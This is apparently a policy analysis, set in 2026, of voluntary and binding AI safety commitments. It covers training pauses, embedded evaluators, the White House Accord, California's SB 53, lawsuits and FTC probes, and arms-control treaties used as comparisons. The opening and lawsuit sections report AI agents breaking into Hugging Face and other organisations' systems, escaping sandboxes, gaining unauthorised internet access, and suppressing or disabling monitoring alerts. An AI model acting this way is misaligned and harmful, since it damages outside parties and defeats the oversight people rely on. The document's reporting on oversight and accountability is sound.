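In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. No binding rule required the companies to stop training, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic later delayed its next model.

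### What the companies paused

OpenAI first paused training in August, when it halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August while it expanded its monitoring.

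The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them internally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

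Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks is the clearest case of a company being more careful than its written policy required, because Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI's August pause is harder to interpret because its framework still contained a duty to halt. That duty explains less of the September pause, which followed a containment failure, not a new finding about what a model could do.

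Both of OpenAI's pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses from their pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose a lower standard for resuming next time, and outsiders would have no written rule to hold it to.

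### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

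An evaluator with enough access could tell whether a company has broken a promise or is keeping it without saying so publicly. This helps outsiders only if the company lets the evaluator publish its findings.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

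Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, so METR's publication rights probably came from bargaining rather than from a guarantee in the September pledge.

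A month before these terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

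Because METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, the October terms address part of Gyges' criticism, but not his point about authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator's supervisors, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and no public law requires it to keep them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

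- Apollo Research is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

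Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access". It also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because a clean report means little to readers who don't know what the evaluator was allowed to see.

Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be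 enough* (2026). That rule might well make an employee with a safety complaint hesitate to contact Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for the White House Accord, which it had signed after the pledge, and did not mention the pledge itself. The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but not employee-like access. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and has not withdrawn the pledge, so it is too early to call this a weakening. But if the company keeps measuring itself against the less strict Accord, the pledge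 could lapse without OpenAI ever withdrawing it.

### The Accord of 29 September

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, as Trump ordered federal agencies that day to replace the older term with the new one. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Amodei, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

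The Accord is one page long and was written quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Zuckerberg had started thinking about what became the pact at a state dinner the week before. If a signatory helped to shape the pledge, a selection effect is likely. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many AI developers already had the internal safety teams that the Accord requires.

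Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well;
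4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The last three layers depend on the first. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could pass weak controls that work as designed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might eventually give auditors something firmer to measure against.

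Crowell & Moring warns that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Governments negotiating a treaty rarely face this risk.

The Accord has no penalty for violations and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "almost like a constitution". The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), mentions doubts about how strict and clear the controls are. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Under the Accord's four layers, by contrast, a company's own staff, its board and an auditor it selects do the checking.

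On 4 October Trump announced a task force to follow up, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had adopted its charter by the middle of the month. Its vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which is separately investigating several AI companies. The task force can get the signatories' attention and publish deadlines, but the Accord gives it no way to penalize a company that misses one.

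### The December deadlines

The signed text had no deadlines, but members of the task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and set some. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. News reports differed on how firm the deadlines were. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes "firm deadlines", while Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, says the companies "will aim" to carry out all the measures. In the White House statement, as quoted in CNA (2026), the wording varies from one step to the next.

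| Due | Step | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Companies "agreed to" it, in CNA's words |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment in critical areas | Companies "agreed to" it, in CNA's words |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Companies "must" do it, in The News International's words |
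| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for the controls | Signatories "committed to" it, in the White House's words |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Companies "will aim to" do it, in the White House's words |

The wording is softest for the only step at which anyone reviews whether the company has complied. A company whose committee first meets in March could say that it had aimed for January. The duty to have minimum standards is firmer, but the deadline may not be hard to meet if each company writes its own standards.

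Hiring an auditor is the easiest step to check, at least if the companies announce whom they hired. But the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement refers only to an external auditor, so it isn't obvious whether a research group such as METR would count. Faisal points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

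As of early December, neither deadline had passed. The companies accepted dates for the Accord when it was only nine weeks old, so its promises have so far become more specific rather than weaker. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due by 1 February, the day after the second deadline, and would be a good place to record which companies had complied.

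### The Accord beside the 2023 commitments

The Accord has six signatories, compared with sixteen for the White House commitments of 2023. Five of the six, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other eleven companies from 2023 did not sign the Accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the September meeting but did not sign, although their companies had signed in 2023.

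The Accord is also narrower in subject matter, since its four layers leave out the 2023 promises on model weights, watermarks, information sharing, research into bias and public reporting. Omitting weight security is a real loss, because Wang and colleagues found less public evidence of compliance there than in any other area. The lack of a duty to publish matters at least as much. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could follow all four layers without giving the public any evidence to score.

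On internal oversight, though, the Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments. Neither names an auditor, but the Accord requires each company to find one, sets the auditor's task and specifies which part of the board receives the results. It also covers models that hack into systems on their own initiative, a danger that events that summer had shown to be real. Since December it has included dates, which the 2023 commitments never did. Researchers could turn much of it into yes-or-no indicators like those Wang and colleagues used, probably with less disagreement over what the words mean.

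The 2023 commitments lapse once comparable regulation is in place. The Accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" over time to turn their steps into law, but say they are committed to them whether or not anyone requires them. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles. If it passed, the companies could argue that their 2023 commitments had lapsed, but they could not use that argument to leave the Accord.

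## Laws that enforce company frameworks, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The companies that signed the White House Accord accepted that its steps might one day become law. California had already turned one kind of voluntary commitment, the safety framework, into law. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company still writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the law enforces whatever the company is promising at the time.

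### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law sets a training threshold of 10^26 computer operations.

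SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The duty to comply is the most important change, because a large developer that ignores its framework now breaks state law, whereas a company that ignored a purely voluntary one risked embarrassment.

The law also specifies some of what the framework must cover. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, lists several required subjects, including:

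- how the company protects unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it makes sure staff carry out its procedures;
- how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

Companies had published the least evidence on model weights under the 2023 White House commitments, so the first item fills a gap. But the items only require companies to cover these subjects and don't set a level of protection. A company with mediocre security could probably satisfy the item on weights by describing its security accurately.

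SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In August 2025, xAI dropped its draft thresholds without giving a clear reason. Under SB 53, a large developer that did the same would have to give one. But the law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper points out, so a company could treat a small but important change of wording as immaterial and leave it unexplained.

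The 30-day rule is also looser than Anthropic's own, which requires the company to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect. As written, the statute would let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model with the weaker safeguard and explain the change four weeks later.

Other parts of SB 53 impose duties that do not depend on what a company promises and that only a change in the law can remove. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish transparency reports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says these must give a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, along with assessments of catastrophic risk. The firm contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Public reports let journalists and researchers check a company's claims, while a regulator may receive details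 that would be unsafe to publish. SB 53 also sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends protections for whistleblowers.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a test case

The table uses version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the pause commitment, to show where SB 53 would apply. It assumes that the policy is the company's framework under that law.

| Conduct | Likely treatment under SB 53 |
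|---|---|
| Removing the promise to pause whatever competitors do | Lawful, if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Training a model without the required safeguards while the old promise was still in the policy | A breach of the duty to comply |
| Failing to publish a Risk Report that the new version requires | A breach of the duty to comply |
| Missing a target in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Probably not a breach, because the policy calls the goals "not hard commitments" |
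| Replacing "separate internal reviewers" with a duty to seek internal feedback, as a later version did | Lawful, but the company must explain the change if it is material |

The same distinction applies to the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. If SB 53 had applied, the delay would have been a breach, but the company's later decision to lengthen the interval would have needed only an explanation.

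Even the justification may not be very informative. Anthropic never mentioned a pause in its announcement of version 3.0, so a regulator would have to decide whether the announcement justified the most important modification or only the document as a whole. The policy's introduction is more direct, which would help the company.

The table's assumption may also be wrong, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate compliance document alongside their older policies. If SB 53 requires a company to follow only the compliance document, the company can keep its boldest promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them would not violate the law. Outsiders therefore need to know which document contains a promise before they can tell whether the law supports it.

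SB 53 may also discourage firm promises. It increases the penalty for breaking a promise but does little to deter a company from weakening one in advance, so a careful lawyer might well advise replacing "will" with "may". So far, though, legal duties seem to have made the frameworks more complete. Several companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, and OpenAI's compliance document again covered manipulation.

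### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate conduct that may be unfair or deceptive. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, notes that this can include misleading users. A deception claim concerns the difference between what a company told people and what was true, so it can apply even if the company was free to say nothing about safety.

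A deception case is probably easiest to make against a false statement about current practice. If a company says it monitors every test and it doesn't, the statement is false when made. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. An openly announced revision is harder still, since customers can read the new text. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment would therefore make a weak deception case. A company that secretly ignored such a promise while leaving it on its website would be much more exposed.

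Consumer law is also a poor fit for some people who felt misled by Anthropic, because their complaints were about recruitment, lobbying and assurances from employees, not a product.

California is now testing the theory against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so the state could pursue it even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

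In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The alleged assurance described current practice, so the claim avoids the main difficulty with promises about the future. Boone's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

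OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The case has just begun, and a court may reject the state's account. But if companies conclude that candid incident reports mostly help their opponents in court, they may publish fewer voluntarily, which would make legal reporting duties such as those in SB 53 more important.

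Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, those penalties would matter only if the court counted very many violations. A court order could have a more lasting effect, because OpenAI couldn't revise it at will, as it can revise the monitoring rules it announced in August.

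A month earlier, on 14 October, eight states had sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case concerns a product already in use rather than a framework for future models, so it is closer to ordinary consumer protection.

### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed its own investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House Accord. The investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties.

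On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a document demand of more than 50 pages. It asked for material on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could then compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. The demand came on the day Anthropic pitched its stock market listing to investors. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

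As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced legal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He believes, based on logs from the incidents, that the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, companies would find it harder to blame an incident on unpredictable AI.

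Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which in October told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed such reports in some cases. Because the same official has a role in both the voluntary scheme and the investigation, companies have a reason to take the Accord seriously even though it carries no penalties. But this pressure depends on who holds the office and what the administration wants, and either could change faster than a statute.

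### Federal attempts to override state law

State laws can also disappear before companies have complied with them for long. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their laws on AI and automated decisions. Bonta urged congressional leaders to remove it, arguing that states could respond more flexibly to fast-moving technology. Congress dropped the provision that July, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Newsom approved SB 53 less than three months later.

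Other attempts followed. By October 2026, Bonta said he had opposed three federal efforts to prevent states from regulating AI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Those efforts did not stop California from serving that subpoena or suing OpenAI the following month. Still, a successful federal override could end SB 53's duties for every company at once, while leaving the companies' voluntary frameworks in place.

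Some state officials support federal regulation. In September 2026 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The effect of a federal law on durability would depend on its content. It could set a national minimum that states may exceed, or it could remove state rules and put little in their place.

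### The Council of Europe's unfinished treaty

A treaty would make such changes harder, at least in principle. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed, not including China, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

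Only the European Union has ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), more than 20 months after signing it. The European Parliament had earlier approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The convention is therefore not in force. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The European Union counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more are needed. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 15 December 2026 would have brought it into force on 1 April 2027.

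More than two years after the signing ceremony, the convention's text is unchanged and its list of signatories is growing, but its main duties do not yet bind anyone. Over a similar period, many of the companies that made the Seoul commitments published frameworks, and some revised theirs more than once. The treaty's slow start shows that a binding agreement can be too slow to affect conduct in its first years, but not that this one will be weak once in force.

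### How the convention treats companies

Each party must apply the convention to the use of AI by public authorities and by private companies acting on their behalf. The rule for other companies is less strict. A party must "address risks and impacts" from their use of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

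Three parties have made such declarations. Norway will apply the main principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, which already binds companies. The convention may therefore change little in practice for companies in the EU, although it gives the EU a duty to other parties as well as to its own citizens.

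A party may change its declaration at any time without the other parties' consent, and the convention sets no notice period. The treaty's rule on companies therefore resembles a company's own framework, because whoever owes the duty can revise how they carry it out. But the new approach must still fit the convention's purpose, and the state can't use it to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

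The rest of the convention is much harder to change. An amendment needs approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party. A government that wanted to regulate its AI companies less strictly would therefore have little reason to seek an amendment or leave the treaty. It could instead file a new declaration, which would reduce the treaty's effect on companies without changing its text or membership.

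### Exceptions, oversight and the way out

The convention exempts much of what AI companies' safety frameworks cover. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The testing condition could matter for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, if the incident exposed private data. Training a dangerous model in secure isolation would probably fall outside the treaty.

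Even within its scope, the convention leaves states a lot of choice. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country may be able to comply with laws it already has. Parties should require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". They must assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the convention doesn't require them to impose one. It also has nothing like the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

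The treaty's oversight rules are more demanding than anything in the White House Accord. Each party must set up an independent body with enough powers and expertise to oversee compliance. Each party must also report on its measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that. If parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty has no court and imposes no fines, so the pressure to comply comes mostly from other governments.

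The convention allows only one reservation, for federal countries, whose central governments may not control everything their regions do. A country that uses it must still apply the convention to its central government. On some matters that belong to its regions, it only has to inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the federal government would have to encourage states to take certain measures on AI, although it has repeatedly tried to stop them from regulating it.

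Any party can leave the treaty by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, without giving a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so the party remains bound for roughly three to four months after giving notice. This notice period is much shorter than the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. It is longer than any notice Anthropic gave the public before changing its policy, but the difference is smaller than one might expect from a treaty.

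Some European politicians want a stronger agreement. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution proposed nuclear non-proliferation as the model.

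## Arms control agreements, ratified and unratified

The Council of Europe's convention is too new to show how long binding commitments last. Arms control has a record of more than fifty years, in which the same governments have made both binding and voluntary commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, ratified some agreements and signed others that never took effect. Sometimes they announced that they would exercise restraint as long as the other side did.

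### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, and it entered into force that October. It barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The thinking was that a country with good missile defenses might risk striking first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome them.

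Because neither side could inspect the other, each relied on its own satellites and radars. Both promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites and radars or hide anything from them. A joint commission met to discuss doubts about compliance.

That was enough to catch a large violation in 1983, when American satellites spotted a huge early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars of this type only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help guide a missile defence. Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

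From 1985 the Reagan administration also tried to get around the treaty by arguing for a new interpretation that would have let it test defences in space. The Senate resisted, and the Clinton administration later dropped the idea.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. He didn't accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

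Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but not a threat to its security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. The United States began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. It had 44 by the end of 2017, well below the treaty's ceiling of 100, though the treaty also banned nationwide defences of any size. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's response to the withdrawal, but Russia might have built some of them anyway.

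### The INF Treaty and its long violation

The INF Treaty, in force from 1 June 1988, eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a continuous watch outside one missile plant in each country. The treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended in 2001.

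According to the United States, Russia was testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and said in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied that the missile's range reached 500 kilometres and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. On-site inspections might have settled some of these disputes, but they had already ended.

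The INF Treaty's withdrawal clause was much like the ABM Treaty's and required six months' notice. The Trump administration gave notice at the start of February 2019, citing Russia's 9M729 missile, and suspended its obligations at once. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. Russia suspended its obligations in return, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty permitted research, which the United States had started before leaving.

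Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. This political promise, which had something very like a competitor clause, lasted until August 2025, when the foreign ministry announced that the conditions for it had disappeared. It's doubtful that the promise restrained Russia much. If the American charge was right, Russia had already deployed the 9M729 when it made the promise. In November 2024, it fired a different intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

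### New START, before and after February 2026

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two exchanged data and notices about their forces. Either could withdraw on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests, but neither did. The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once by up to five years. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for the full five years in 2021.

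The treaty's verification system failed well before the treaty expired. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, and in January 2023 the State Department declared that this broke the treaty. The next month Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. In March a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). A day later the diplomat said that Russia would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement.

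New START had no provision for suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and began to withhold its own data, but Russia promised to stay below the main limits. For its last three years, the treaty worked rather like a political commitment. The limits still applied, but each side had to trust the other or count its weapons by satellite. In its report on 2024, the State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, but it could no longer send inspectors to check.

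New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it never got a response. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have run out in August. By October, in Kommersant's account, the two countries had no treaty limits, no tacit understandings and no talks on new ones, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they don't limit arsenals.

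Trump, Putin and China's leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) describes calls for fewer nuclear weapons, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* found no concrete agreement beyond a pledge to talk about reducing risks. Trump wants any new deal to include China. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make deep cuts first.

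### Leaving the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 has many more parties than the nuclear treaties, but no superpower has joined it. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear them.

Verification depends mostly on the parties' own annual reports on their stocks, minefields and progress. A party that doubts a report can request an explanation, due within 28 days, and take the matter to a meeting of all the parties. A majority of the parties there can send up to nine experts, who must give at least 72 hours' notice, but the host may restrict their access to protect sensitive sites.

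A party can withdraw after giving six months' notice and fully explaining its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

Five states, all near or next to Russia, have now left the Ottawa Convention. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their intention to withdraw in March 2025, and Baltic Sentinel quotes their reason as an "unstable security environment characterized by Russian aggression". Finland followed. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, published by the country's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, attributes the decision to Finland's defence needs after the invasion of Ukraine and says that Finland still supports the convention's humanitarian aims. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the exits took effect on 27 December 2025 for the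 three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

Poland moved fastest afterwards. Within days of its exit it announced plans for 14.7 million mines, which would give it one of the world's largest stocks, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

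Finland is taking longer, partly because it destroyed its stocks after joining the convention in 2012 and has to start again. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that the army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and have mines made in Finland by 2028. Buying abroad is harder than it used to be, because many of Finland's defence partners still belong to the convention and may not sell mines. On that schedule, the treaty will have left Finland without a mine arsenal for about two years after its obligations ended.

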